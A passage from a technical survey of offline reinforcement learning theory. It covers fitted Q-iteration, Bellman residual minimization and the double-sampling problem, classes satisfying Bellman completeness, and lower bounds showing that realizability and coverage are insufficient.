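C · ln(|F|/δ) / ( ε² · (1−γ)⁴ ).

The functions f_k don't have to converge for this to hold. Chen and Jiang note that fitted Q-iteration may oscillate forever, but under closure every late iterate is good.

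The theorem is more useful for showing how the bound scales than for the bound's absolute size. In the grid example with C = 400, a million candidate functions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in Chen and Jiang's proof give a bound of about 900 billion transitions. Raising the number of candidates to a trillion less than doubles this figure, but raising γ to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

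Reusing the data in every round correlates the errors in different rounds. Munos and Szepesvári compared reuse with drawing a fresh sample each round, for a related algorithm with access to a simulator, and found that reuse makes better use of a fixed number of samples when γ is close to 1. Many rounds are then necessary, and dividing the samples among them leaves little data for each.

### The double-sampling problem

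Bellman residual minimization dispenses with the rounds. It looks for a function f in F whose Bellman error f − T f is small on average over the data. If a learner could compute ‖f − T f‖²_μ for every f, it would not need closure. Q* has a Bellman error of zero, and applying the propagation argument to a single function f gives

‖f − Q*‖_ν ≤ √C · ‖f − T f‖_μ / (1−γ),

so any function with a small Bellman error must be close to Q*. In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9 and data split equally, the squared Bellman error of (w, 2w) is 0.34·w². Its minimum is at w = 0, the correct answer, although fitted Q-iteration diverges on the same class and data.

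The difficulty is that T f contains an average over next states, while the dataset usually has only one next state for each pair. The obvious estimate is L_D(f; f), the loss from fitted Q-iteration with the candidate in both places. For a fixed pair (s,a), let Y be the random label r + γ · max over a′ of f(s′,a′). Its mean is (T f)(s,a), so the expected value of (f(s,a) − Y)² is (f(s,a) − (T f)(s,a))² plus the variance of Y. Averaging over the data gives

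L_μ(f; f) = ‖f − T f‖²_μ + γ² · E[ Var( max over a′ of f(s′,a′) | s,a ) ].

The same variance term was harmless in fitted Q-iteration because it depended only on the previous function and so was equal for all candidates. Here it depends on the candidate being evaluated, so a function can lower its loss by assigning similar values to all possible next states. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, compare the term to a penalty that favours smooth functions. Statisticians often add such penalties but reduce them as data accumulate, whereas this one stays the same size.

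A two-step example with no discounting and one action per state shows the effect. State s gives no reward and leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. The reward is 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂, and then the episode ends. The true values of (s, s₁, s₂) are (0.5, 1, 0). Suppose half the data come from s and a quarter each from s₁ and s₂.

| Candidate | Squared Bellman error | Variance term | Naive loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
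| (0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| (0.5, 0.75, 0.25) | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |

For the true values, the label at s is 1 or 0, and both differ from the prediction of 0.5 by 0.5. Half the data come from s, so the loss is ½ · 0.25 = 0.125. The wrong candidate, (0.5, 0.75, 0.25), has an error of 0.25 at both s₁ and s₂, but it brings the labels at s closer together. Its total loss is 0.0625, half that of the true values and the smallest naive loss of any three numbers.

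The wrong values can lead to wrong decisions. For example, we can add a state where the learner chooses between going to s₁ and taking a guaranteed reward of 0.8. Going to s₁ is worth 1, but the naive method estimates its value at 0.75, so the learner takes the 0.8.

The naive loss fails because the transition from s is random. If every transition were deterministic, the variance term would be zero and the naive loss would equal the squared Bellman error. The function class does not cause the failure, because the set of all triples is closed. With this class and unlimited data, fitted Q-iteration would find the true values in two rounds.

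### A helper class for the variance

Antos and colleagues proposed subtracting an estimate of the variance. They developed the method for evaluating a given policy, with T^π in place of T, and used it inside an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Chen and Jiang analyse the version for T, which solves

min over f ∈ F of max over g ∈ G of [ L_D(f; f) − L_D(g; f) ].

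Both losses use the same labels, which come from f. In expectation, both contain the same variance term, so it cancels:

L_μ(f; f) − L_μ(g; f) = ‖f − T f‖²_μ − ‖g − T f‖²_μ.

The inner maximization picks the g closest to T f. If G contains T f, the last term disappears and only the squared Bellman error remains. In the three-state example, both candidates have the same backup, (0.5, 1, 0), so a G containing only that function is enough to compare them. The corrected losses are 0.125 − 0.125 = 0 for the true values and 0.0625 − 0.03125 = 0.03125 for the wrong ones, so the true values now have the lower loss.

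If G does not contain T f, the method subtracts too much, and the score of f is too low by the squared distance from T f to G. A bad function can then score as well as a good one. The two-state environment is an extreme case when F and G are both the multiples of φ, the two states have equal data, and γ = 5/6. The best fit to the backup of φ is then φ itself, because 6γ/5 = 1. The corrected loss is therefore zero for every w, and even with infinite data the method cannot distinguish the right coefficient, 0, from 1,000. Using the constant pairs (c, c) as G solves the problem without adding a parameter, since every backup in this environment is a constant pair.

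G has to contain the backup of every function in F, not only of those near Q*, because the method needs the backups of bad candidates to reject them. When G = F, this requirement is Bellman completeness.

Chen and Jiang prove that this minimax method needs on the order of C · ln(|F||G|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴) transitions if F contains Q* and G contains all the backups. The corrected loss estimates the squared Bellman error with an error of order V_max² · ln(|F||G|/δ)/n, and the rest of the proof is the same as for fitted Q-iteration.

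A more careful last step improves the dependence on the horizon. Jiang and Xie use an identity for any function f and policy π:

(value of π predicted by f) − (true value of π) = E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ] / (1−γ),

where d^π is the discounted frequency with which π visits each pair. To derive it, write f as its own Bellman error plus its backup, replace the f inside the backup in the same way, and continue along the trajectory. A related inequality bounds the loss of the greedy policy π_f by

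( E_{d^π*}[ T f − f ] + E_{d^π_f}[ f − T f ] ) / (1−γ).

The inequality has only one factor of 1/(1−γ), so the requirement falls to order C · ln(|F||G|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)²), a 10,000-fold reduction at γ = 0.99. By the same inequality, the data must cover the optimal policy and the policy the algorithm outputs. Since the output policy is not known in advance, the simplest assumption is that the data cover every policy.

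Chen and Jiang show that when G = F, any function that fitted Q-iteration leaves unchanged also solves the minimax problem. If the smallest attainable minimax loss is positive, no such function exists and fitted Q-iteration cannot converge. But a loss of zero does not guarantee convergence. In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, w = 0 has zero loss and stays fixed, but fitted Q-iteration moves away from it when started at any other value.

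For linear classes, Antos and colleagues prove that their method gives the same answer as least-squares temporal difference learning, an older algorithm that solves for a function equal to the best linear fit to its own backup. In the two-state environment, this means solving w = (6γ/5)·w. Every w is a solution if γ = 5/6, and otherwise the only solution is w = 0.

### When closure holds only approximately

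The proof for fitted Q-iteration also shows what happens when F is not quite closed. The regression error then includes a misfit of at most I(F), the inherent Bellman error, here measured in the data-weighted norm. The misfit passes through the same steps as the sampling noise. Chen and Jiang's general bound therefore contains the term

2·√C · I(F)/(1−γ)²,

which does not shrink as n grows. Jamieson calls the inherent Bellman error an "irreducible approximation floor".

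Munos and Szepesvári had already proved a bound of this form for fitted value iteration, which learns values of states instead of state-action pairs. With enough samples and rounds, the loss is at most

2γ/(1−γ)² · C^(1/p) · I(F) + ε,

where p is the power to which the regression raises its errors (2 for least squares). Their C is less strict than a single worst-case ratio. It is a discounted average over the number of steps m of how strongly any sequence of policies can concentrate the state distribution after m steps. This concentration may grow with m, as long as discounting outweighs the growth.

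The factor in front of I(F) is large. For least squares with γ = 0.9 and C = 4, it is 360. If rewards are at most 1, so that values are at most 10, an inherent Bellman error of 0.01 allows a loss of 3.6. With γ = 0.99, the same error gives a bound of 396, which is vacuous because values are then at most 100.

Munos and Szepesvári observe that the inherent Bellman error is infinite in the counterexamples of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy and of Baird (1995), so the bound is consistent with divergence. Limiting the weights makes the inherent Bellman error finite, but the algorithm can still converge to the wrong values. In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9 and |w| ≤ 1, fitted Q-iteration starting from a positive w converges to w = 1. The inherent Bellman error is 0.58 in the data-weighted norm, and the propagation argument bounds the value error by about 8.2. The actual error is 1 at state 1 and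 2 at state 2, which is the largest the function class allows, so the bound is loose by a factor of about four.

Antos and colleagues separate two kinds of approximation error. The first is small when F contains a function with a small Bellman error for each policy the algorithm might evaluate, which is a form of realizability. The second measures how far backups can fall outside F, and they say it enters their bound because of the subtracted term with the helper function. Their terms can confuse modern readers, because they call the realizability error the "inherent Bellman error" and the closure error the "inherent one-step Bellman error". Their guarantee improves only as n^(−1/4), partly because they did not use the variance argument described above. But it allows infinite classes and data from a single long trajectory, in which successive transitions are not independent.

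Enlarging a class can break closure, but Munos and Szepesvári show that richer classes can reduce the inherent Bellman error in smooth environments. Suppose that a small change in the state causes only a small change in the rewards and transition probabilities. Then the backup of any function with values between −V_max and V_max is also smooth, with a smoothness constant that does not depend on the function. All these backups therefore belong to one fixed set of smooth functions, and a sequence of classes that approximates this whole set ever more closely has an inherent Bellman error that tends to zero. Polynomials and wavelets, with their values cut off at ±V_max, can serve as such classes. Approximate closure is therefore possible without knowing the environment in detail, but when states have many dimensions, approximating every smooth function takes a very large class.

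### Two next states from a simulator

A simulator offers another solution to the double-sampling problem. Jiang and Xie credit it to Baird, who proposed drawing two independent next states, s′ and s″, from the same pair (s,a). Let Y′ and Y″ be the two labels computed from f. Because they are independent, the expected value of the product

( f(s,a) − Y′ ) · ( f(s,a) − Y″ )

is (f(s,a) − (T f)(s,a))², with no variance term. In the three-state example with the true values, the two draws from s agree half the time, giving a product of 0.25, and disagree half the time, giving −0.25. The average is zero, as it should be. For the wrong candidate the average over all the data is 0.03125, its true squared Bellman error.

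If the learner can draw a second next state from the same state and action, it needs no helper class. F must contain Q*, and the data must have a moderate concentrability coefficient, but no class has to contain the Bellman backups of other functions. Chen and Jiang exclude this kind of access from their setting for this reason. Learners that can reset to an earlier state also have it. For fixed datasets, Antos and colleagues considered using nearby states as substitutes but decided against it because the method would need a definition of "nearby".

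A second draw does not help fitted Q-iteration in the same way. Munos and Szepesvári's algorithm draws many next states for every action at each sampled state, which makes its labels as accurate as desired, but their bound still includes the inherent Bellman error. In the two-state environment, every transition is deterministic, so the labels are already exact and a second draw would repeat the first. Fitted Q-iteration still diverges because the class cannot represent those labels.

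## Environments and function classes that satisfy Bellman completeness

Theorists have proved closure for a few families of environments. Most of the proofs show that the Bellman backup depends on the current state and action only through information that the function class can already represent. No such proof exists for neural networks trained on realistic tasks, and the experimental evidence is indirect.

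### Tables and linear MDPs

A table with a separate entry for each state-action pair can represent every function of state and action, including every Bellman backup, so it satisfies Bellman completeness. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, completeness still holds when the entries are restricted to between 0 and V_max = R_max/(1−γ), because every backup is then nonnegative and at most R_max + γV_max = V_max.

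Linear MDPs extend this to large state spaces. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, require that for known features φ with d entries,

P(s′|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ(s′)⟩ and R(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_R⟩,

where θ_R is an unknown vector and μ(s′) is an unknown vector for each possible next state. A table is the special case with one indicator feature per pair. Another special case has features that are nonnegative and sum to 1. The environment then has d fixed lotteries over next states, and φ(s,a) gives the proportions in which action a mixes them. There may be billions of states, and μ may have as many free parameters, but the learner never has to estimate μ itself.

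To see why, take any function f, linear or not, and write V_f(s′) for the largest value of f(s′,a′) over actions a′. Then

(T f)(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_R⟩ + γ · Σ_{s′} ⟨φ(s,a), μ(s′)⟩ · V_f(s′) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_R + γ · Σ_{s′} μ(s′)V_f(s′)⟩.

The vector on the right does not depend on s or a, so the backup is linear in φ, with d weights to estimate. The same calculation works for T^π, and since Q^π = T^π Q^π, every policy has a linear value function.

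This is much stronger than closure, because it holds for arbitrary f. In a linear MDP, any class that contains all linear functions of φ is closed, whatever else it contains. *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this to show that closure in a linear MDP still holds when exploration bonuses are added, even though the bonuses are not linear in the features.

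### Low-rank MDPs

In a low-rank MDP the same equations hold for some features φ*, but φ* is unknown. Suppose the learner has a set Φ of candidate feature maps that includes φ*. Jiang and Xie take F to be the union, over all φ in Φ, of the functions linear in φ. Every Bellman backup is linear in φ*, so F contains the backups of all its functions, including those linear in other features. Taking the union increases the statistical complexity only slightly. A cover of the union needs at most |Φ| times as many functions as a cover for one feature map, so a million candidates add at most about 14 to the logarithm of the covering number.

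The argument fails if φ* satisfies only linear completeness. Suppose two states lead to each other, with one action and no rewards, so that T(x, y) = (γy, γx). The multiples of (1, 1) are closed under T. But if (1, 2) is also a candidate feature, the union F of the two classes is not closed, because the backup of (1, 2) is (2γ, γ), which is a multiple of neither feature.

### Merging states

Another way to shrink a state space is to group the states and use functions that, for each action, give every state in a group the same value. Chen and Jiang prove that this piecewise-constant class is closed exactly when the grouping is a bisimulation, meaning that any two states in the same group have, for every action, the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group.

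The backup of a piecewise-constant function depends only on the reward and the probabilities of moving into each group. If the grouping is a bisimulation, these are equal within each group, so the backup is also piecewise constant. Conversely, if the class is closed, rewards must agree within groups because the backup of the zero function is R. The probabilities of moving into any group x must also agree, because the backup of the function that equals 1 on x and 0 elsewhere is R(s,a) + γ · P(x|s,a).

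Suppose the machine from the first section is in a room with a clock that does not affect it, and each step takes an hour. Ignoring the clock is a bisimulation, and so is recording the exact hour. Recording only whether it is noon is not a bisimulation, because 11 o'clock and 5 o'clock fall into the same group but only 11 o'clock leads to noon. The resulting class lies between two closed classes and contains Q*, but it is not closed. To guarantee closure, a state description that includes an irrelevant detail must also include whatever predicts that detail.

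In this example the failure is harmless. Least squares on a piecewise-constant class takes an average within each group, so it is an averager, like the nearest-neighbour smoothing in the previous section. Fitted Q-iteration therefore converges to Q* with unlimited data that cover every group.

### Linear completeness without a linear MDP

Linear completeness is strictly weaker than the linear MDP assumption. For example, an environment with no rewards satisfies linear completeness if every state-action pair has the single feature φ = 1. The linear class then consists of the constants, and the backup of a constant c is γc, so the class is closed whatever the transitions are. A linear MDP with this feature would need P(s′|s,a) = μ(s′), so the next state would have the same distribution after every state and action. An environment with two states that each lead only to themselves violates this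 condition.

This trivial environment is a counterexample to a proposition in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (Yang and Wang, 2019). The proposition states that if the reward lies in the linear class, the class has zero Bellman error if and only if the transitions are linear in the features. The calculation for linear MDPs above proves the "if" part, but the "only if" part is false, as Zanette and colleagues proved in 2020. They cite Yang and Wang only for the "if" part and do not comment on the other.

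In their own counterexample, the learner has to find out the rewards at the two ends of a corridor. The agent starts in the middle with just enough time to reach either end, and there are no rewards elsewhere. It can step left, step right or stay put. One feature equals 1 for stepping right when all earlier steps also went right, and 0 otherwise. A second feature does the same for left. After any detour, the agent can no longer reach an end in time, so the value is 0. Before the last step, a backup turns the weights (w₁, w₂) into (max(w₁, 0), max(w₂, 0)), so the class is closed on the reachable states. The example is not a linear MDP with two features, because the matrix of transition probabilities would then have rank at most 2, and the action of staying put alone gives an identity matrix, whose rank is the number of cells.

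If the features of one action are halfway between those of two others, a linear MDP requires its next-state distribution to be an equal mixture of theirs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the halfway action instead leads with certainty to a third state, whose features are halfway between those of the states the other two actions lead to. Any linear function of the features therefore has the same expected value at the next state as it would under the mixture.

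If Bellman completeness is strengthened to require that the backup of every function be linear, including functions outside the class, it becomes equivalent to the environment being a linear MDP. The backup of the zero function is R, so R is linear. For each state z, the backup of the function that equals 1 at z and 0 elsewhere is R(s,a) + γ · P(z|s,a), so P(z|s,a) is also linear, as a linear MDP requires.

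A related claim varies the policy instead of the function. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) credits Jin and colleagues with showing that if the linear class is closed under T^π for every policy π, the transitions are linear. In that form the claim needs a further condition, because the merged environment is closed under every T^π too. It is enough that every state z has two actions, b and b′, with different features. Take two policies that differ only at z, where one picks b and the other b′, and a linear f that gives the two actions different values. The backups of f under the two policies differ by

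γ · P(z|s,a) · ( f(z,b) − f(z,b′) ).

A difference of two linear functions is linear, so P(z|s,a) is linear. Closure under T is a weaker condition because T always uses the greedy action.

Under linear completeness alone, the backup of a non-linear function may not be linear in the features. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* gives a two-step example with a single feature. The usual proofs for exploration methods that add non-linear bonuses therefore need more than linear completeness. Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for such a method by assuming that the class contains the backup of every function with a bonus added. This condition is weaker than assuming a linear MDP, and their mixture example satisfies it.

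Definitions of linear completeness also differ in how they bound the class. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) bounds the values a function can take. Some definitions also bound the length of the weight vector, which the paper calls overly restrictive. If a feature equals 1 at one step and 0.1 at the step before, representing the same value at the earlier step takes a weight ten times as large. The values stay bounded, but a fixed limit on the weights would rule out the environment.

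### Linear-quadratic control

In linear-quadratic control, a standard model in engineering, the next state is s′ = As + Ba + noise, where A and B are matrices, and the reward is minus a quadratic cost. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) proves that every linear policy has a quadratic value function. Proving closure under T takes a little more work, and the one-dimensional case is enough to show the argument.

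Let s′ = s + a + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance σ², and let the reward be −s² − a². Take a quadratic function f(s,a) = −(ps² + 2qsa + ra²) + c with r > 0. Its best action is a = −(q/r)s, which gives V_f(s) = −ks² + c with k = p − q²/r. The backup is

(T f)(s,a) = −s² − a² − γk(s + a)² − γkσ² + γc,

which is again quadratic. With γ = 0.9 and a start at f = 0, k takes the values 0, 1, 1.47 and 1.57 and converges to about 1.59.

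However, the class of all quadratics is not closed. The backup of f(s,a) = 2s² − a² contains the term +0.8a², so the backup grows without limit as the action gets larger, and the next backup is infinite. Requiring ps² + 2qsa + ra² to be nonnegative everywhere makes the class closed, since k is then at least 0 and the backup meets the same requirement. Evaluating a fixed linear policy needs no sign restriction because T^π involves no maximum.

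Linear-quadratic control also satisfies closure without being a linear MDP, and it is a more natural example than the corridor. It is not a linear MDP because the backup of a non-quadratic function is usually not quadratic. All-policy realizability also fails. For example, without noise, the policy a = |s| doubles positive states and sends negative states to zero, so no single quadratic gives its value for both positive and negative states.

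Closure here depends on details that real systems often lack. If actions must lie between −1 and 1, the maximum of −(s + a)² over actions is 0 for |s| ≤ 1 and −(|s| − 1)² otherwise, which is not a quadratic function of s. Closure is also harder to get when the target is the whole distribution of total reward instead of only its mean. *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) gives a closed class for this target under a linear policy, but leaves unclear how to design one of bounded complexity for two common methods, which represent the distribution by quantiles or by probabilities on a fixed grid.

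### Closure from a class of candidate environments

The families so far restrict the environment. A construction by Chen and Jiang places no restriction on the dynamics, but the learner needs a finite set 𝓜 of candidate environments that contains the true one. Write Q*_M and T_M for the optimal value function and the Bellman operator of candidate M, and define

F = { Q*_M : M ∈ 𝓜 } and G = { T_M Q*_M′ : M, M′ ∈ 𝓜 }.

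Because the true environment is one of the candidates, F contains the true Q* and G contains the true Bellman backup of every function in F. G has at most |𝓜|² members, so its log-size is at most 2·log|𝓜|. The bound for the minimax algorithm in the previous section then grows only with log|𝓜|.

A learner whose set of models contains the true one therefore gets closure without a further assumption, though it still needs coverage. The result concerns only the amount of data needed, and computing Q* for every candidate model and then searching F and G may take far too long.

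Jiang and Xie describe a version with a single class, for evaluating a policy π. It starts from any F and repeatedly adds T_M^π f for every f in F and every M in 𝓜. Each round multiplies the size of the class by at most |𝓜| + 1. With a million candidates in 𝓜, 30 rounds increase the log-size by about 414, which is still manageable. The class is only approximately closed, because the backups of the functions added last may be missing. But each missing backup differs from some member of the class only in the part of its value that comes from more than 30 steps ahead, and discounting reduces that difference to at most γ^30 times its undiscounted size.

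A learner that has only value functions cannot build G this way, because doing so requires the transitions of every candidate. In the two-state example, changing only the transitions changed the backup of (1, 2) but not F or Q*, so F and Q* do not determine which functions G should contain. A learner that knew the two possible sets of transitions could include both backups, but it would then have a model class, not just value functions.

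A correct model class is also a strong assumption. When states are camera images, some model in the class must give the right probabilities for every detail of the next image, including details that don't affect reward.

### Evidence from neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks mostly assume closure. In *Going Beyond Linear RL*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) consider networks with d input features and one hidden layer of k units. Given a simulator and a closed class of such networks, their algorithm needs poly(d, k)/ε² samples, compared with d^poly(1/ε) for a baseline that approximates the network by a polynomial. They prove the same kind of bound under a condition they call "policy complete", which this report calls all-policy realizability. When transitions are deterministic, realizability of Q* is enough, but their bound is then exponential in k.

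Closure is an assumption in these theorems, and it is hard to justify from the network's architecture alone. The backup takes a maximum over actions and then an average over next states, and maxima and averages of networks with k hidden units are not generally networks with k hidden units. Closure therefore has to come from the structure of the transitions, as it does in a linear MDP.

Experiments suggest that features from ordinary training don't have this property to a useful degree. In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) ran batch algorithms on features from networks already trained on the same task, which should favour the method. Errors still grew substantially across a range of tasks, and the algorithms were stable only when the data distribution was very close to that of the policy being evaluated. A failure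 of closure could cause this, but so could poor coverage of the feature directions that matter, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two.

Chang, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, tried to train features that are closed. Their method, BCRL, relies on a simple test for evaluating a fixed policy π. A linear class is closed under T^π if and only if there are a matrix M and a vector ρ such that

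Mφ(s,a) = γ · E[ φ(s′,π(s′)) ] and ⟨ρ, φ(s,a)⟩ = R(s,a).

The current features must linearly predict both the reward, with weights ρ, and the discounted average of the next features, with matrix M. If they do, the backup of the function with weights w has weights ρ + Mᵀw. Conversely, if every backup is linear in the features, backing up w = 0 gives ρ, and backing up each single feature and subtracting ρ gives a row of M. In the two-state environment where both states lead to state 2, a single feature equal to 1 at state 1 and 2 at state 2 fails this condition, because M would have to equal 2γ at state 1 and γ at state 2.

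BCRL trains a network to make these prediction errors small. It also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix on the data to stay above a threshold, which ensures coverage and keeps the features from collapsing into copies of each other. When transitions are random, the double-sampling problem occurs again, and BCRL again corrects for it by using a helper class to estimate the variance and subtracting that estimate. If the network can represent a feature map that is exactly closed and has good coverage, the learned features come close to closure as the dataset grows.

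The experiments used four simulated robot tasks with camera images as input. Each dataset had 100,000 samples, or about 200 trajectories, from a policy much worse than the one to be evaluated:

| Task | Score of target policy | Score of policy that collected the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finger Turn Hard | 927 | 226 |
| Cheetah Run | 758 | 192 |
| Quadruped Walk | 873 | 236 |
| Humanoid Stand | 827 | 277 |

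Chang and colleagues ran the same sequence of regressions on features from BCRL and from two established methods: CURL, which learns by contrasting cropped video frames, and SPR, which learns by predicting its own future features. Errors grew exponentially with the CURL and SPR features, but not with BCRL's features in any task. BCRL ranked four policies of different quality about as well as fitted Q-evaluation, the policy-evaluation counterpart of fitted Q-iteration, and better than the other methods tested. The Humanoid Stand task remained difficult.

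One of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of closure. They added 100,000 samples from the target policy so that every method had data covering it, and training for closure still improved the estimates. *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022), the paper on the same method, reports that both the closure objective and the coverage requirement were crucial. This is good evidence that moving features towards closure helps, but it concerns one policy at a time. Closure under T^π for a single π is much weaker than closure under T, which involves a different greedy policy for each function.

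More recent work has not made closure much easier to check. Steier describes it as "rarely checkable in practice" and proposes an indirect diagnostic that fits value functions by regularized linear regression on data from a random policy and checks whether the Bellman residuals on held-out data grow with the horizon. Growing residuals suggest that closure may fail, but they are hard to interpret when transitions are random, because a squared residual computed from one observed next state includes the variance of the labels, which can also grow with the horizon in a perfectly closed class. Small residuals do not establish closure either, since the diagnostic examines only the functions that the regressions produce, and closure concerns every function in the class.

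## Batch learning: proofs that realizability and coverage are not enough

Fitted Q-iteration can diverge even when the class contains Q* and the data cover every state, as it did in the two-state environment. That is a weakness of one algorithm, since Bellman residual minimization succeeds in the same environment. Some other method might succeed in every environment where both conditions hold. To prove that batch learning needs more than realizability and concentrability, we must show that every algorithm fails in at least one such environment. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019 but could not prove it.

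### The conjecture, and two kinds of proof that cannot work

Chen and Jiang's conjecture concerns a family of environments with the same states, actions and discount factor. The learner receives a dataset from one environment and the class F of optimal value functions for the whole family. The conjecture is that for some such family, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy from a number of transitions polynomial in C, log|F|, 1/(1−γ), 1/ε and 1/δ.

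They added one restriction, which is that the learner may see a state s only through its value profile, the list of values f(s,a) for every f in F and every action a. Fitted Q-iteration needs no other information about the state. The restriction is meant to stop the learner from exploiting knowledge of the transitions in the family, which a method based on value functions is not supposed to have.

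Most lower bounds in statistical learning theory, including the one for the tree, use a family of exponentially many problems. Chen and Jiang show that this approach must fail here if the learner can see the states. A learner that knows the family 𝓜 can build a closed pair of classes from it, as in the previous section, and the number of transitions it then needs grows only with log|𝓜|. With 2^H environments, log|𝓜| is 0.69·H. A hard family therefore has to be so large that even log|𝓜| transitions are too many to collect.

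The other approach takes a very small environment and hides the identities of its states. Sutton and Barto's textbook has an example in which two environments look the same through value profiles, although one function has different Bellman errors in them. But the example gives the same profile to two states with different optimal values, so the class is not realizable. Chen and Jiang found that this flaw is unavoidable when the data include every state-action pair reasonably often. If each state has its own profile, the learner can tell the states apart and estimate their rewards and transitions. If several states share a profile, the learner can merge them. Realizability guarantees that merged states have the same Q*, so averaging the Bellman equation over them leaves Q* unchanged:

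average of ( R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′) ] ) = average of Q*(s,a) = Q*(s,a).

Q* therefore solves the merged model too, and the learner can find it with a number of samples polynomial in the number of states. A counterexample must have either a huge number of states or data that miss some of them, and the construction that settled the conjecture has both.

### Linear classes and feature coverage

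The first lower bounds to follow concerned linear classes and a weaker kind of coverage. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assumed that the value function of every policy is linear in d known features, with feature vectors of length at most 1. For coverage, they required the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[φφᵀ], averaged over the data at each step, to be 1/d. This is the largest possible value, and it means that the data vary equally in every direction of feature space. In ordinary regression, these two assumptions are enough for accurate predictions at every input, including inputs that never appear in the data, because the squared error of the estimated weights is of order d/n with n examples.

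Over H steps, the same assumptions are not enough. Wang and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

Their environment has two actions and, at each step, m = d/2 numbered ordinary states and one special state. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next step's special state, and the second leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same number. The special state always leads to the next step's special state. Each ordinary state has a separate feature for each action. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the m ordinary states' feature vectors for the first action, divided by √m to keep its length at 1.

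If the first action has value v in every ordinary state, a linear function must assign the special state the value m·v/√m = √m·v. Wang and colleagues choose the special states' rewards so that they have this value. The value of the special state therefore grows by a factor of √m with each step back from the end. At the last step, ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1 with mean r₀, which is either 0 or m^(−H/2). The episode starts in the special state, whose value is 0 if r₀ = 0 and 1 if r₀ = m^(−H/2).

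The dataset contains only ordinary states. All its rewards before the last step are zero, so the learner has to detect r₀ from the coin flips at the end. With d = 8 and H = 20, the environment has 100 states, r₀ is either 0 or about one in a million, and telling these apart takes on the order of a trillion samples. The standard method, one least-squares regression per step, gives an unbiased estimate here, but it multiplies the sampling error by √m = 2 at every step, which compounds to a factor of a million.

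Closure would prevent this, but the linear class is not closed here. If r₀ = 0 and a function gives the next special state the value 1, its backup is 1 for the first action in every ordinary state and also 1 in the special state. A linear function with those values in the ordinary states would have to give the special state √m. The backup of a function is linear only if the function already has the right value at the special state. Wang and colleagues point out that the same regressions need only polynomially many samples if the linear class is closed under T^π for the policy being evaluated.

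*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) shows that, with discounting, two states are enough to make learning impossible even from infinite data. For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose state 1 has feature 0.9, gives no reward and leads to state 2. State 2 has feature 1, leads to itself and gives an unknown reward r. The true values are 9r and 10r, so the class is realizable with weight w = 10r. If all the data come from state 1, the only equation the learner can check is 0.9w = 0 + 0.9w, which holds for every w. Yet the average squared feature in the data is 0.81, close to the maximum of 1.

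*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that such failures can occur without noise or a badly chosen dataset. The learner observes exact rewards and transition probabilities instead of samples, and its data come from the best distribution that anyone could fix in advance for the whole class of problems. It still needs exponentially many observations, although a learner that can interact with the environment does not.

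None of these results settles the conjecture, because concentrability fails in all of them. In the first two, the policy spends time in a state that is missing from the data. In Zanette's family, no data distribution has a bounded concentrability coefficient, according to Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They also explain that adjusting the data would not help, because these constructions have deterministic transitions. There is then no double-sampling problem, so under concentrability the naive loss would succeed with realizability alone, and a proof of the conjecture therefore needs random transitions.

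### Two families that produce the same data

Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture with a family of environments in which the learner makes a single decision. Their theorem holds for any number of states |S| ≥ 9 and any γ between ½ and 1. There are two actions, and F contains two functions. F contains Q^π for every policy π, which is more than the conjecture required, and the concentrability coefficient is at most 16. Yet, for fixed constants c and c′, any algorithm that uses fewer than c·|S|^(1/3) transitions loses at least c′/(1−γ) in some environment in the family. The result also holds for learners that see the states themselves, so the restriction to value profiles was unnecessary.

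Every episode starts in the same state. Action 1 leads to a state W, where the episode stays forever and the reward is 3γ/8 per step. Action 2 leads to one of many intermediate states, and from there to one of the final states X, Y and Z, where the episode also stays forever. The reward per step is 1 in X and 0 in Y. Actions after the first have no effect.

The intermediate states are of two kinds. "Planted" states lead to X or Y, and "unplanted" states lead to Z or Y. Action 2 always leads to a planted state, chosen uniformly at random, so no policy can ever reach an unplanted state or Z. The learner does not know which states are planted. It also does not know whether the environment is "low", meaning that action 2 is the worse choice, or "high", meaning that it is the better one:

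| | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average reward per step after a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Average reward per step after an unplanted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chances of X, Y, Z from a random intermediate state | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

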